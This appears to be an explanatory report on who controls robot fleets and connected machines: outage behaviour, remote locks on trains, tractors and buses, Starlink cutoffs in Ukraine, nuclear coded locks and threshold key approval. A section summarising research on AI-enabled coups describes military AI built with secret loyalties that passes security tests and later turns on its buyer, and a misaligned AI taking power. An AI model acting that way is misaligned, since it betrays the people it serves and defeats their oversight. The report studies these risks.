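| Shared software | Waymo's construction-zone fault, 2026 | The server, the link and the staff | Restrict where the cars drive, then send a correction |

A backup helps only if it doesn't fail for the same reason as the original. Two mobile networks that depend on the same power supply may both go down in a blackout. A second server that runs the same faulty program will probably crash in the same way.

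Shared software is the hardest to back up, because every car has the same fault. The fault can come from a bad update or from a situation the engineers never considered, such as the freeway closures that Waymo's cars kept entering. Nothing stops working, so the company may notice only when several cars make the same mistake. Fixing it can also take much longer than restoring a server. Waymo's first freeway trips with the corrected software were on June 25, according to its recall filing, but its cars were still only about to return to Bay Area freeways on July 30, according to Barmann (2026), in *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall*. That was more than two months after Waymo had restricted them.

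A recovering server can fail again if too many machines reconnect at once, such as 4,000 cars in the same second. Engineers therefore usually have each machine wait a random time before reconnecting. Spread over five minutes, 4,000 reconnections would average about 13 a second.

### What a machine does when it loses contact

A machine that loses contact usually can't tell why. A crashed server, a dead mobile network and a deliberate attack all look like silence. Its designers therefore have to choose in advance what it will do, and each choice creates a hazard:

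| Behaviour | Where it suits | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Stop at once | A slow robot in a closed workplace | Blocks roads, invites rear-end crashes and strands passengers; a drone that stops its motors falls |
| Park safely | A road vehicle with working sensors | The vehicle keeps moving while it looks for a place, and many vehicles may want the same one |
| Finish the task | A short trip that is nearly over | Nobody can warn the machine about a closure or a fire ahead |
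| Go on alone | Machines that are hard to reach or safer running, such as wind turbines | Nobody can correct or stop it, so a fault or a forged order continues to have effect |

Stopping at once is the simplest response to build and test, and it may be fine for one car on a quiet street. But a hundred cars stopping together can block a city's main roads. Stopped cars also still need power, as happened when Waymo cars ran out of battery in the July 4 gridlock.

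Smith has argued for four years that the industry's definition of a minimal risk condition needs a minimum standard, because a company can apply the term to a car that has stopped in a traffic lane. He adds that a car that pauses in a live lane to wait for remote help, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs at level 3, which would be awkward for companies that sell their service as driverless.

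If a car keeps driving after it loses its connection, the company cannot stop it when a dangerous fault is discovered. An intruder could also send a false order and then cut the link so that nobody could withdraw the order. Similarly, a company can meet California's two-minute limit for sending cars away from an emergency only if it can reach them.

A robotaxi that loses contact with the central system should probably respond in stages. It could drive on normally for a few seconds, since short gaps are common. If contact doesn't return, it could finish a trip that is nearly over, and otherwise leave any freeway or elevated road and park clear of traffic. It would stop in its lane only if its own sensors or controls had failed. Cars should also spread out as they park, so that a hundred of them don't head for the same kerb.

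The same sequence would have helped in San Francisco, where the link probably worked but replies came late. For a car at an intersection, a reply that takes 12 minutes is not much better than no reply. Waymo's cars waited until an agent responded. If they had pulled over somewhere harmless after a set time, many of the intersections would have cleared without more staff.

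## Can makers or governments disable machines that others own?

A maker can disable some of the machines it has sold, because the connection that delivers updates can often also deliver a command to stop. A few makers appear to have done so. No government is publicly known to have ordered a maker to disable a civilian fleet in another country.

News reports use the phrase "kill switch" when someone has deliberately locked a machine, when a test has shown only that the maker could lock it, and when a machine has stopped because it lost a server or company it depended on. An owner needs to know which of these happened because the remedies are very different.

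### The farm machines from Melitopol

In the spring of 2022, Russian troops in the occupied Ukrainian city of Melitopol took 27 farm machines, worth nearly $5 million, from a John Deere dealer and moved them about 1,100 kilometres to Chechnya. The thieves could not start the combine harvesters because somebody had locked them remotely. This account comes from an unnamed person in Melitopol who spoke to CNN, and the German broadcaster DW retold it with some supporting evidence. The Swedish firm Väderstad, whose equipment the troops also took, commented on the dealer's Facebook posts that the machines had been locked remotely. GPS signals placed the machines in and near Grozny, the Chechen capital.

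It is less clear who sent the command. The Washington Times (2022) credits the dealership, while Väderstad's comment leaves open whether the dealer or the maker did it. A dealer that locks its own stolen stock is protecting its property, but a maker could use the same function against an owner by locking a customer's tractor during a dispute. The dealer and the makers in Melitopol presumably wanted the same thing, so the case shows that the function works but not what happens when their interests conflict.

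The lock also came too late to prevent the theft. The thieves could still sell the machines for parts, and some experts told reporters that hackers might get them running again. That was plausible, since some American farmers were already using pirated Ukrainian versions of Deere's software to get around its repair restrictions.

### Trains that would not start after a repair

A maker doesn't need a network connection to stop a machine if the software already contains the conditions for stopping it. Researchers say somebody put such conditions into the Impuls, a passenger train built by the Polish company Newag.

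Koleje Dolnośląskie, a regional railway in south-western Poland, received 11 of these trains in 2017. The railway sought bids for their overhaul in 2021, and Newag lost the contract to an independent workshop, Serwis Pojazdów Szynowych (SPS). By April 2022 the workshop had trains it could not start. It hired Dragon Sector, a group of Polish security specialists, to examine the software in the trains' on-board computers.

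*Newag admits*, an article by Woźniak first published by the Polish news site OKO.press, describes an analysis of what made the trains lock. Some locked after standing still for more than 21 days, as they might during an overhaul. Others locked when their GPS position fell within areas covering the yards of independent workshops. One train locked itself every year on November 21 and December 21, and unlocked on the first day of the following month. An independent workshop had been due to service that train in November 2021. Poland's national computer emergency team judged the analysis trustworthy.

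In its 2025 white paper *Czy polska kolej jest bezpieczna?* ("Is Polish rail safe?"), Newag denies ever installing anything to cause breakdowns or to keep competitors from servicing its trains. It argues that it had no motive, since maintenance makes up only about 5% of its business and breakdowns damage its reputation. It also says that the railway never bought a licence for the control software, and accuses the workshop of taking on work it lacked the means to do.

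The railway may well have neglected the licence, which is a useful warning to anyone buying a robot fleet. But a missing licence doesn't explain why a train would stop on particular dates. The argument about motive is also weaker than it looks, because Newag's own chronology lists the company as one of the three bidders for this contract.

Newag has also changed its account of who might have altered the software. In December 2023 it suggested that competitors had tampered with it. Its later lawsuit against SPS and the researchers states that "no modified Software was installed" during Dragon Sector's work. Woźniak traces the change to a ruling by the European Union's highest court, which allows the lawful purchaser of a program to decompile it to correct errors, including by disabling a function. Dragon Sector had unlocked the trains by changing stored settings without altering the program,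 so Newag could argue that the researchers had corrected nothing and the ruling didn't protect them. That statement may help Newag's copyright case, but it also rules out the researchers as the source of the locks.

Newag is asking for almost 6 million złoty, about €1.4 million. At the first hearing, on August 28, 2024, it asked the court to hold the trial in private, and the judge refused. The court had not then decided who wrote the locking code, and a ruling on copyright alone might never do so. *Litigation over IT scandal involving Newag trains begins* (Krechetov and Savenkova, 2024) reports that the suit also alleges defamation, which would make the truth of the claims more central to the case.

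Polish antitrust and law enforcement authorities have also taken up the case, according to Rollingstock World. Newag says the antitrust office declined to open a case in 2022 and called the matter a civil dispute, but that decision counts for little now because it came before the researchers' findings were public. On the public evidence, the locks very probably existed and somebody designed them to target trains in other companies' workshops, and Newag has not offered a convincing alternative explanation.

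### Ruter's test of Chinese buses

In 2025 Ruter, the public transport authority for Oslo and the surrounding county of Akershus, tested whether a foreign maker could interfere with its buses. It used a new electric bus from the Chinese company Yutong and a three-year-old one from the Dutch company VDL. Drivers took both buses into underground mines to shut out external signals (Fortune 2025, carrying an Associated Press report).

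Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* reports that Yutong has direct digital access to each of its buses for software updates and diagnostics. This includes access to the control system for the battery and power supply through a mobile connection with a Romanian SIM card. Ruter concludes that the maker could therefore, "in theory", stop the bus or leave it unusable. The VDL bus can't receive remote updates, so its maker couldn't disable it this way.

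Ruter did not report that Yutong had ever stopped a bus, or that the testers had stopped one through Yutong's connection. It also found that the cameras had no internet connection, so they could not send pictures to anyone. The test is good evidence that a path to a critical system exists, but it does not show that anyone intended to use it.

Yutong called remote control of its buses technically impossible, according to Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations*. The company said it sends updates only with the operator's explicit approval, and that these affect comfort, the display and diagnostics but not the systems that control the vehicle. It also said it keeps its European vehicle data on servers in Frankfurt.

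The dispute may be partly about words, since stopping a bus is different from steering it. But a connection that reaches the battery and power supply is hard to reconcile with a promise that updates never touch vehicle control. The promise to ask for approval would be more reliable if the bus itself enforced it, because Yutong could skip an approval step that exists only on its own server. Where the data is stored doesn't affect whether a command can reach the bus.

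Ruter's remedy doesn't depend on who is right. Only one route connects the bus's critical functions to the outside world, so Ruter can close it and keep the bus running. Ruter is also adding a delay to incoming signals, which gives its staff time to examine an update before the bus receives it. The delay should work well against a sudden order to stop, but it would be less useful against a lock hidden in an ordinary update, because staff would have to find the lock first, and in Poland that took specialists.

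Isolation will also get harder. Ruter compares today's buses to a car from 2016 and expects later models to have more closely connected systems, especially as they take over more of the driving. It plans to set stricter security terms for its next purchases while isolation still works. According to Bus-News, it would rather add protection than reject technology out of fear.

Owners can also close only the routes they know about, which rules out a hidden one like Unitree's remote-access service.

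### Cars that lost their connection

In late November 2025, the engines of Porsches in Moscow, Krasnodar and other Russian cities shut down or would not start. Rolf, Russia's largest dealership group, said the cars had lost contact with their factory-installed satellite alarm system. The Moscow Times' *Hundreds of Porsche Owners in Russia Unable to Start Cars* (2025) quotes a Rolf representative who thought somebody might have done this deliberately, but adds that no evidence supports the idea. Porsche had not commented when the article appeared.

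The Porsche failures in Russia seem more likely to have been an accident than a deliberate lock, but the cause remains unproven. People had reason to suspect a lock because Porsche stopped deliveries to Russia after the invasion of Ukraine. However, a failed server, an expired service contract or jammed signals could have had the same effect. Some owners got their cars going by switching off or restarting the alarm module, and others by disconnecting the battery for up to ten hours. A deliberate lock would probably have been harder to clear, although a badly designed one might not have been.

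The case shows a tradeoff in anti-theft design. A thief can defeat a lock that engages only on command by blocking the signal. Making the machine lock after a period without contact removes that weakness, but an outage can then lock out every honest owner.

The second design can disable robots that nobody has stolen. If 300 robots in a fleet of 10,000 went offline and half of those still offline reconnected each week, a rule that locked robots after two weeks without contact would disable 75 of them. If the central server failed for longer than two weeks, the rule would disable all 10,000.

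Owners can also lose a service when the company providing it goes out of business. Fisker, an American maker of electric SUVs, filed for bankruptcy in June 2024. Its cars could still drive, but owners lost online services and could no longer count on the company for updates. American Lease, a New York firm that rents cars to ride-hailing drivers, had agreed to buy about 3,000 unsold Fiskers. It then told the bankruptcy court that Fisker had said the cars' connection could not be moved to a server outside Fisker's control.

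American Lease would have owned the cars without controlling the system behind them. A warehouse that buys 200 humanoids from a start-up takes the same risk, and the consequences could be worse if the robots need the maker's server to work at all. The buyer can reduce the risk by requiring the maker to agree, before the sale, to hand over the server software and the necessary keys if it goes out of business.

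### Has a government ordered a shutdown abroad?

The known cases involve companies. The nearest public example of a maker disabling civilian machines abroad involves solar inverters, which convert power from solar panels for household use. In November 2024, inverters made by the Chinese company Deye stopped working in the United States and elsewhere. Sol-Ark, an American company that sold Deye's products under its own brand, blamed Deye, with which it was in a dispute over sales rights. There is no public evidence that the Chinese government was involved.

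Governments can also cause a shutdown without ordering one. In July 2025 the European Union imposed sanctions on Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft. Microsoft then cut Nayara off from email and other services. Nayara called the decision unilateral and sued in Delhi, and Microsoft restored its access. The same could happen to a robot fleet if its maker decided that sanctions barred it from serving a customer.

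Governments have legal power over makers. China's National Intelligence Law requires Chinese organisations to support state intelligence work. The United States can use sanctions and export controls to stop American companies from serving a foreign customer. A European city that buys Chinese buses and American robots would depend on both governments, though it may reasonably trust one more than the other.

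The lack of a known government order is fairly good evidence that no government has disabled a large civilian fleet this way, because thousands of owners would notice. It is much weaker evidence that none will. Using this power would reveal it and ruin the maker's export business, so a government that had it would probably save it for a serious crisis.

### American rules on foreign-made machines

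The United States has responded mainly by restricting where machines and their software come from. Its rule for cars addresses remote control most directly. In 2024 the government opened an inquiry into Chinese cars it feared could be "piloted or disabled remotely" (CarExpert, 2025). The Commerce Department published the resulting rule in January 2025.

The U.S. Senate has bills on humanoids but no comparable rule. The *ROBOT Act of 2025*, which the Republican Bill Cassidy introduced with the Democrat Chris Coons, aims to reduce the security risk from humanoids produced in certain countries. An opinion piece, *The Dominance of Chinese Humanoid Robotics and a Rare Bi-Partisan Congressional Bill*, summarises the terms of a second bill, the American Security Robotics Act, from the Republican Tom Cotton and the Senate's Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer.

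| Measure | What it restricts | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department rule on connected vehicles | Sale of passenger vehicles with certain connection or self-driving technology from companies tied to China or Russia | In effect since March 2025; software limits start with model year 2027, hardware limits with model year 2030 |
| Federal Communications Commission (FCC) listing of foreign drones | Approval of new foreign-made drone models and key parts, which they need before sale | Since December 22, 2025, with exemptions |
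| ROBOT Act of 2025 | Humanoids produced in certain countries | Introduced as a bill |
| American Security Robotics Act | Federal purchase or use of ground robots from companies connected to a foreign adversary | Introduced as a bill |

The car rule treats the power to write a vehicle's software as the main danger, which fits the evidence about updates. But it covers only vehicles weighing up to about 10,000 pounds. A city bus weighs far more, so the rule would not have covered the buses that worried Ruter. The Commerce Department said it would deal with trucks and buses separately.

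The drone listing covers every foreign country, including China and American allies. Under it, people can still fly the DJI drones they own, and shops can still sell models that the FCC had already approved. DJI challenged the decision in court in February 2026.

Under the FCC's rules, listing a drone would also have restricted changes to approved models, an unexpected problem that could have left American owners without security fixes. In January 2026 the FCC allowed such updates to continue, at first until January 1, 2027. Cutting off a foreign maker completely would end its power over the drones, but it would also remove the only company able to repair their software. A government trying to protect its citizens from a foreign shutdown could end up gradually disabling their machines itself.

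Pressure for action on Chinese humanoids has come partly from American competitors. The Star's *US sounds alarm over China’s humanoid robots amid security concerns* (2026) reports on a House hearing in March at which witnesses, including executives from Boston Dynamics and Scale AI, urged a coordinated response to Chinese makers and singled out Unitree. That month Damion Shelton, a co-founder of Agility Robotics, told a Senate subcommittee about a flaw that allowed remote takeover of a Chinese humanoid, according to Alias Robotics' *Our research on humanoid robot security made it to the U.S. Senate*. These companies would gain from restrictions on Unitree, but the security flaws are real, and outside researchers found them.

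Other evidence against Unitree concerns its links with China's armed forces. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party wrote to the defence and commerce secretaries and the head of the FCC that the company had sold robots to universities known for weapons research. It also cited a Unitree robot that carried a rifle in a 2024 exercise by Chinese and Cambodian forces. This evidence is a reason not to fund the company or put its robots on a military base, but it doesn't show that Unitree would disable a customer's robot or that Beijing has asked it to.

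If a national security agency made the necessary finding, the FCC could in principle list foreign humanoids as it listed drones, since humanoids also contain radios. The two Senate bills will lapse if Congress doesn't pass them before its term ends in early January 2027.

Limits on new sales are easier to enforce than technical tests, and they suit military bases and police forces, where even a small risk may be too much. For most other buyers, Ruter's approach seems better because it protects machines already in service and guards against careless or failing makers as well as hostile ones. A ban based on nationality would not have protected a Polish railway whose trains came from a Polish company.

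### Theft, safety and dependence

The best evidence that remote locks deter theft comes from phones. In 2013 Apple added a lock that thieves could not easily remove, and over the next year iPhone thefts fell by 40% in San Francisco and 25% in New York. Other causes may have contributed, but the drop was large, and the lock gave thieves an obvious reason to steal fewer iPhones. A lock deters only thieves who know about it beforehand. Locks should work reasonably well for robot dogs and humanoids, which are expensive and easy to resell, but they won't deter a thief who wants only the motors or batteries.

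Apple's lock also belongs to the phone's owner, who turns it on and can remove it. It protects owners without giving anyone a new reason to lock them out. Many lenders and car dealers instead kept control themselves, fitting cars with devices that let them disable the car when a borrower missed a payment. In 2010 a former employee of a dealership in Austin, Texas, used such a system to disable more than 100 customers' cars. The devices gave the customers no benefit and let anyone who could log in disable their cars.

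Makers have a stronger case for stopping a machine that has become dangerous. If a humanoid's new software made it strike people, waiting for thousands of owners to read an email would be irresponsible. But makers can use safety as a pretext for other aims, or a safety measure can advance those aims incidentally. In 2021, after a child died in an accident involving Peloton's Tread+ treadmill, the company sent an update that locked the machine until the user entered a code. At first the feature worked only with a paid membership, so people who had bought the treadmill outright could not use it without a subscription. Peloton backed down after complaints, but owners had no way to refuse the update.

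A safety stop should therefore be narrower than an anti-theft lock. The maker could bring the machine to a safe state, block the faulty function, tell the owner why, and restore everything else. For example, a humanoid with a dangerous arm movement may still be able to walk to its charger. The owner should also have a right to appeal to someone outside the company, since the maker has a stake in the decision.

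Buyers can check much of this before they sign a contract. They can disconnect a sample robot from the internet for a month, as Ruter disconnected its buses, and see whether it still works. They can also have an independent workshop repair it. They can ask the maker to list every condition under which the software will refuse to run, and to accept a financial penalty for any it omits. A penalty would matter most for conditions like those in the Polish trains, which a short test would probably miss.

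## Does central command concentrate power, and can it be divided?

A good contract can protect the buyer of a robot fleet from the fleet's maker, but it doesn't protect people who face robots that someone else commands, such as a crowd in front of police machines. Their protection has traditionally come from the ability of soldiers and police officers to refuse orders.

In August 1991, hard-line Soviet officials tried to seize power in Moscow. Commanders of the KGB's elite units balked at storming the Russian parliament building, whereas robots that checked only the credential on an order would have attacked. Some tank crews went over to the building's defenders, and the coup collapsed within three days.

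### The argument that robots make coups easier

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-enabled coups* (2025), a report from the research group Forethought, that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, take over an established democracy. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to that person alone. The leaders of an AI company could build secret loyalties into its systems, such as military robots that pass their security tests and later turn on the government that bought them. A small group could also keep the most capable systems to itself and use them to plan, hack and design weapons.

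In Filan's interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson says that coups without AI depend on many people going along with them. In a military coup, part of the armed forces seizes power and has to persuade the rest not to resist. In an executive coup, a leader who already holds office removes the limits on their power.

Applied to robot fleets, the argument needs four premises:

1. Seizing power takes the cooperation of many people, and some of them may refuse.
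2. Robots can do the work of the people who might refuse.
3. Robots obey whoever holds the right credentials.
4. A small group can get those credentials and keep them until resistance is too late.

History partly supports the premise about refusal. In 1989 Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead the 38th Army against protesters in Beijing. The army arrested him, his troops went in under other officers, and soldiers killed hundreds of people, possibly thousands. Refusal works when enough people refuse at once, so a plotter who needs fewer people has a better chance. Davidson and his co-authors point out that past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the army stayed out of the way. Robots therefore wouldn't have to replace a whole army.

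The claim that robots can do the work is the weakest today. In half a year, AgiBot alone ships several times as many humanoids as a battalion has soldiers (several hundred to a thousand), but those robots work in factories, shops and laboratories. Nobody has shown a robot unit that can occupy a ministry, control a crowd and make arrests without human soldiers beside it. Drones are further along. Swarmer's software has cut the crews of some Ukrainian units by two-thirds, which also leaves a third as many people who could refuse an order. Robot skills are improving quickly, so this limit may not last long.

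Robots generally obey whoever holds the credentials, though they can reject some orders, as Waymo's cars do with unsafe routes. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want governments to require military AI to refuse illegal orders too. Unlike a soldier, a robot programmed to refuse could not be frightened or bribed into obeying. However, it is hard to program a robot to tell a lawful order to clear a square from an unlawful one, and anyone who controls the update channel can delete the refusal rule.

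A supplier can also act as a check on a government by refusing its demands, though the government can punish the supplier or look for a more willing one. According to *From oversight to coercion* (2026), Anthropic would not remove safeguards that prohibited the use of its AI for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. In March 2026 the Trump administration declared the company a supply chain risk. The case is about AI models, but a robot maker could face the same choice.

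A small group's chance of getting and keeping the credentials depends on who is in it. An outsider would have to steal them, and a maker that notices can usually replace the keys or block the intruder from its server. A president or defence minister may already control them lawfully. Robot forces therefore seem to increase the danger of an executive coup more than the danger of theft by outsiders. Existing security measures do little to prevent an executive coup, because every order would come from an authorised user.

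### Replies to the argument

The most obvious obstacle to concentrating command is that robots are divided among rival companies and agencies. Waymo's staff can't command Tesla's cars, and a Unitree robot doesn't accept orders meant for a Boston Dynamics one. The United States has roughly 18,000 police agencies, and if each held its own key, nobody could take over all their robots with one key. That division could disappear without anyone planning it if most agencies rented robots from one supplier and managed them through its cloud service. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers. This helps only if the government doesn't then connect all the systems to a single fleet server.

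Laws and courts also limit what a commander can do. California barred Waymo from the state's freeways in November 2026, and Waymo complied. Courts work best against a leader who removes limits over months or years, because there is time to sue. They are slow to respond to a coup that takes a weekend, and their rulings need people, and perhaps one day robots, to enforce them.

Because robots need human maintenance, another group of people has the chance to refuse. Most humanoid robots run for only a few hours on a charge, and their joints and batteries wear out. Technicians, electricity workers and parts suppliers could all stop cooperating. Their refusal would make it hard to govern a country with robots for long, but a plotter might need the robots for only a day or two. Refusal will also have less effect if robots learn to repair other robots.

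Central command makes ordinary life safer. Waymo could send its construction-zone fix to the whole fleet within two weeks, and the public knew which company to hold responsible. If each car had a separate owner who could refuse the update, some cars would probably still be running the old software. Taxis can block a road but can't occupy a parliament, so for a taxi fleet this benefit clearly outweighs the risk of a coup, while the balance is much closer for armed robots.

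Few critics have responded directly to *AI-enabled coups*. The online discussion of the report is mostly about a different danger, that AI systems might take power for themselves. One participant argues that a person who attempted a coup with AI would also make it very easy for a misaligned system, one with aims its makers didn't intend, to take power, because the plotter would have to trust the AI and couldn't easily use people to control it.

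A ruler who replaced human guards with robots would depend completely on whoever wrote the robots' software. That dependence might deter a careful plotter, but people who attempt coups often take large risks.

### Starlink in Ukraine

The best-documented case of private control over a wartime system is Starlink, the communications link that Elon Musk's company SpaceX runs and that connects Ukrainian troops and many of their drones. SpaceX can stop operators from flying many of these drones by switching off the link, even though it has no credential for the drones and gives them no orders.

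In late September 2022, during a Ukrainian counteroffensive, Musk told a senior engineer to cut coverage in areas including Kherson, according to three people familiar with the order who spoke to Reuters (Insurance Journal, 2025). Staff deactivated at least a hundred terminals. Surveillance drones lost their connections, and long-range artillery units struggled to aim. A Ukrainian military official said the outage stopped troops from surrounding a Russian position in Beryslav, though Ukraine later recaptured the town.

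SpaceX called the Reuters report "inaccurate" but didn't name any error. Musk didn't respond to Reuters, but had written a few months earlier that "We would never do such a thing." Semafor's *Musk reportedly limited Ukraine’s Starlink access during 2022 counteroffensive* (2025) attributes the story to Reuters, so it doesn't independently confirm it. The length of the outage is uncertain. A signals specialist in the Kherson region remembered it lasting several hours, while a drone expert in southern Ukraine remembered several days.

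The account is probably right in outline. It rests on three people who knew of the order and several others who lost their connection. A denial without details is weak evidence against them. The reason for the order is less certain. The three people believed Musk feared Russia would respond to Ukrainian advances with nuclear weapons, a fear some senior American officials shared.

A separate dispute concerns Crimea. Musk's biographer, Walter Isaacson, wrote in 2023 that Musk had ordered Starlink to disable coverage there before a Ukrainian attack on Russian ships. Musk replied that coverage had never existed in Crimea and that he had refused a request to turn it on. Isaacson later conceded that his account was flawed. Refusing to extend a service is different from cutting it off before an attack, but either decision would give one businessman a say in a military operation.

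Paying for Starlink didn't bring control over it. Poland has bought about 25,000 terminals for Ukraine, roughly half the country's total, and pays their subscriptions. During the Kherson outage, Ukrainian officials called the Pentagon in a panic and got few explanations. The Pentagon signed its own agreement with SpaceX later, in mid-2023.

SpaceX's control has also helped Ukraine. Russian troops had obtained terminals through third countries, and by the end of 2025 they were attaching them to attack drones, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Blacking out the whole front would have cut off Ukraine's own forces, so Ukraine and SpaceX drew up a list of approved Ukrainian terminals so that SpaceX could turn off the others. Russia had lost access by February 5, Ukrainian officials told The Washington Times (2026). The block was already reducing Russia's ability to strike Ukrainian supply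 lines, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Russia’s Quest to Intensify the Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign*. Few other methods could have disabled thousands of enemy terminals so quickly without harming Ukraine's own.

Eight months later, on October 14, Ukraine's own drones using Starshield, the military version of Starlink, began losing their connections above 160 kilometres an hour, according to Meduza's *How Ukraine’s military uses Starlink* (2026). The threshold fell to between 60 and 80 the next day and rose again a day later. Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian communications specialist, said that the armed forces had no warning and that the limits disrupted several missions, according to The Insider's *SpaceX limits StarShield speeds on Starlink terminals used by Ukrainian drones* (2026). *How Ukraine is using SpaceX to escape Elon Musk* (Averre, 2026)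 reports that the limits also made some of Ukraine's best interceptor drones nearly useless against Russian attacks.

Reports differ on when service returned. According to The Record's *Ukraine says Elon Musk's Starshield service restored after restrictions disrupted drone missions*, a defence ministry source said on October 15 that terminals worked on the move again, but Meduza reports that the limit was tightest that day. The ministry did not announce the end of the speed restrictions until around October 24, according to Ravid (2026), in *Speed restrictions on Musk's Starlink lifted in Ukraine, defense ministry says*.

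People also disagree about who gave the order. Unnamed sources told Reuters that it came from inside the White House (Banco and Slattery, 2026, *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House*). Musk said that the US military and the president determine Starshield's limits. Trump and his defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, both denied ordering the change (EconoTimes, 2026, *Trump Says Starshield Is “Back” in Ukraine After Reported Service Limits*). The change came during a dispute between Trump and Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, which makes a political decision likely but doesn't prove who made it. At the end of October, Averre still considered the question open.

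The two episodes may therefore show different people using the same control. Musk apparently decided alone in 2022, while in 2026 his company may have carried out a government's wish. In both cases, the soldiers who depended on the link had no say and no warning, and nobody had to publish a record of the order.

Ukraine and its allies are now looking for alternatives to Starlink (Tucker and Lawrence, 2026, *Ukraine is finding workarounds for Starlink. Its NATO allies want their own*), but these lag behind it. OneWeb, a European service with more than 600 satellites, has heavier terminals that cost up to $10,000, and the European Union doesn't expect to launch the first satellites of its own network, IRIS², until 2029. The first satellite of a planned Ukrainian network reached orbit in October on a SpaceX rocket, and SpaceX is also due to launch OneWeb's next satellites. A second link gives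 Ukraine some independence from Starlink, but SpaceX still decides whether many of the satellites are launched.

Polish foreign minister Radoslaw Sikorski argued for paying for duplicate providers: "In wartime, you want redundancy." A drone that can switch between two providers loses service only if both fail or refuse.

### Coded locks on nuclear weapons

Governments have faced a similar problem with nuclear weapons since the 1950s. The United States kept many of them in allied European countries and worried about who might use them. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered the installation of permissive action links, locks that disable a weapon until someone enters the right code. The computer scientist Steven Bellovin collected their public history in a 2004 talk, *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography*.

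The locks protected mainly against allies, but also against terrorists, enemy troops and rogue American officers. The military strongly opposed them. Officers resented the suggestion that they couldn't be trusted, and feared that a lock might keep a weapon from working when they needed it. Senior generals also resisted because they thought Kennedy too young and too liberal, according to *When your security is too secure*, a post on a cryptography mailing list. The generals eventually accepted the locks, partly because locked weapons were safer to keep near the front, where Soviet troops might capture them.

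Installing the locks took decades. In 1974 some American weapons in Greece or Turkey still had no coded lock, and as late as 1981 half the locks were mechanical combination locks. Bellovin also repeats the claim that the launch code for missiles based in the United States was eight zeros for years. The Air Force has denied it. If the claim is true, it suggests that people who dislike a control may install it and then make it worthless.

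The precedent has three lessons for robot fleets. The secret that unlocks a weapon isn't stored inside it, so taking one apart doesn't reveal the code, much as a robot that stores only a public key can't leak the private one. Different groups of weapons have different codes, which limits the damage from any single leak. A newer lock also disables the weapon permanently after too many wrong codes. This suits a bomb better than a robot, because anyone who could send a robot wrong codes could permanently disable it.

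The comparison has limits. Most importantly, the locks make a rogue general less dangerous but do nothing about a rogue president. They moved control from officers in the field to the top of the government, where no one else has to agree to the president's launch order. Carrying out the order does take several people. A Minuteman missile launch, for example, normally requires two officers in each of two separate control centres. But these officers have no part in the decision, and their training is meant to ensure that they carry out a valid order.

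Nuclear weapons also sit idle nearly all the time, so a slow approval procedure causes little disruption, whereas a robot fleet acts constantly. A manufacturer can change a fleet's software remotely, including the software that checks the codes, but a technician has to visit a warhead to modify it.

In 1971 the Soviet Union declined an American offer of permissive action links, the coded locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, and relied instead on people watching each other. It gave joint control of its weapons to the military, the KGB and a political officer, whose organisations distrusted one another. All three ultimately answered to the Communist Party, so this arrangement, like the locks, protected better against a rogue officer than against the leadership.

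### How threshold approval works

Threshold approval requires a minimum number of key holders to agree, for example two of three. Uptane uses it for the keys that sign vehicle software, and it could also cover other far-reaching orders, such as switching off or arming every robot.

The simplest version stores three public keys in each robot. The robot acts only on an order that has at least two valid signatures. It has to count the signatures itself, because an intruder on the fleet server can skip a count done there.

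Another version splits one key into shares. Suppose the secret is the number 7. A computer picks a random number, say 5, and draws the line *y* = 7 + 5*x*. The three holders each get one point on the line:

Holder 1: 7 + 5 × 1 = 12

Holder 2: 7 + 5 × 2 = 17

Holder 3: 7 + 5 × 3 = 22

Any two points determine the line and therefore the secret. Holders 1 and 2 can calculate 2 × 12 − 17 = 7. A single point is consistent with every possible secret, so a thief with one share learns nothing. Real systems use enormous numbers and arithmetic that wraps around, like the hours on a clock. Combining the shares on one computer would briefly recreate the key there, where somebody could steal it, so the better systems let two holders sign jointly without ever assembling the key.

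The benefit is easy to calculate. Suppose that each key has a probability *p* of theft in a given year, and that each theft is independent of the others. A thief who needs two of three keys succeeds with probability

3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³

With *p* = 1%, this is 0.000297 + 0.000001 = 0.000298, or 0.0298%. A single key would have a 1% chance of misuse, so the rule cuts the risk to about a thirtieth.

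The same formula gives the chance that the fleet's managers can't act when they need to. If each holder is unavailable 1% of the time, at least two of the three are unavailable 0.0298% of the time. Other rules improve one of these risks at the expense of the other:

| Rule | Chance of misuse | Chance that the holders can't act |
|---|---|---|
| One key | 1% | 1% |
| Any one of three keys | 2.97% | 0.0001% |
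| Two of three keys | 0.0298% | 0.0298% |
| All three keys | 0.0001% | 2.97% |
| Three of five keys | 0.001% | 0.001% |

Requiring two of three keys is better on both measures than requiring a single key, which explains much of its popularity. Requiring three of five looks better still, but in practice the extra keys may add almost nothing.

### When keys are not independent

The calculation assumes that stealing one key doesn't make it easier to steal another. Suppose instead that the three holders share an office, and that there is a 0.1% chance each year of a break-in that exposes all their keys. The total chance of misuse becomes

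0.1% + 99.9% × 0.0298% ≈ 0.13%

That is more than four times the earlier figure, and the shared office accounts for most of it. Requiring three of five keys in the same office would lower the total only to about 0.101%. Putting one of the original three keys in another building, under a different manager, would lower it far more.

Requiring several approvals gives little protection if one break-in can defeat them, as two cryptocurrency thefts show. In 2022 thieves took about $600 million from the Ronin network, which required five of nine keys to approve a withdrawal. One company, Sky Mavis, held four of the keys and still had access to a fifth, so breaking into that company was enough. In February 2025 thieves took about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit. Several people had to approve the transfer, but they all relied on the same outside supplier's software, which the thieves had altered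 to show false details.

A robot company could easily repeat these mistakes. Its three key holders might use the same model of security chip, log in through the same identity service, or read the same dashboard before approving an order. To be independent, each approver needs a separate way to see what the order will do.

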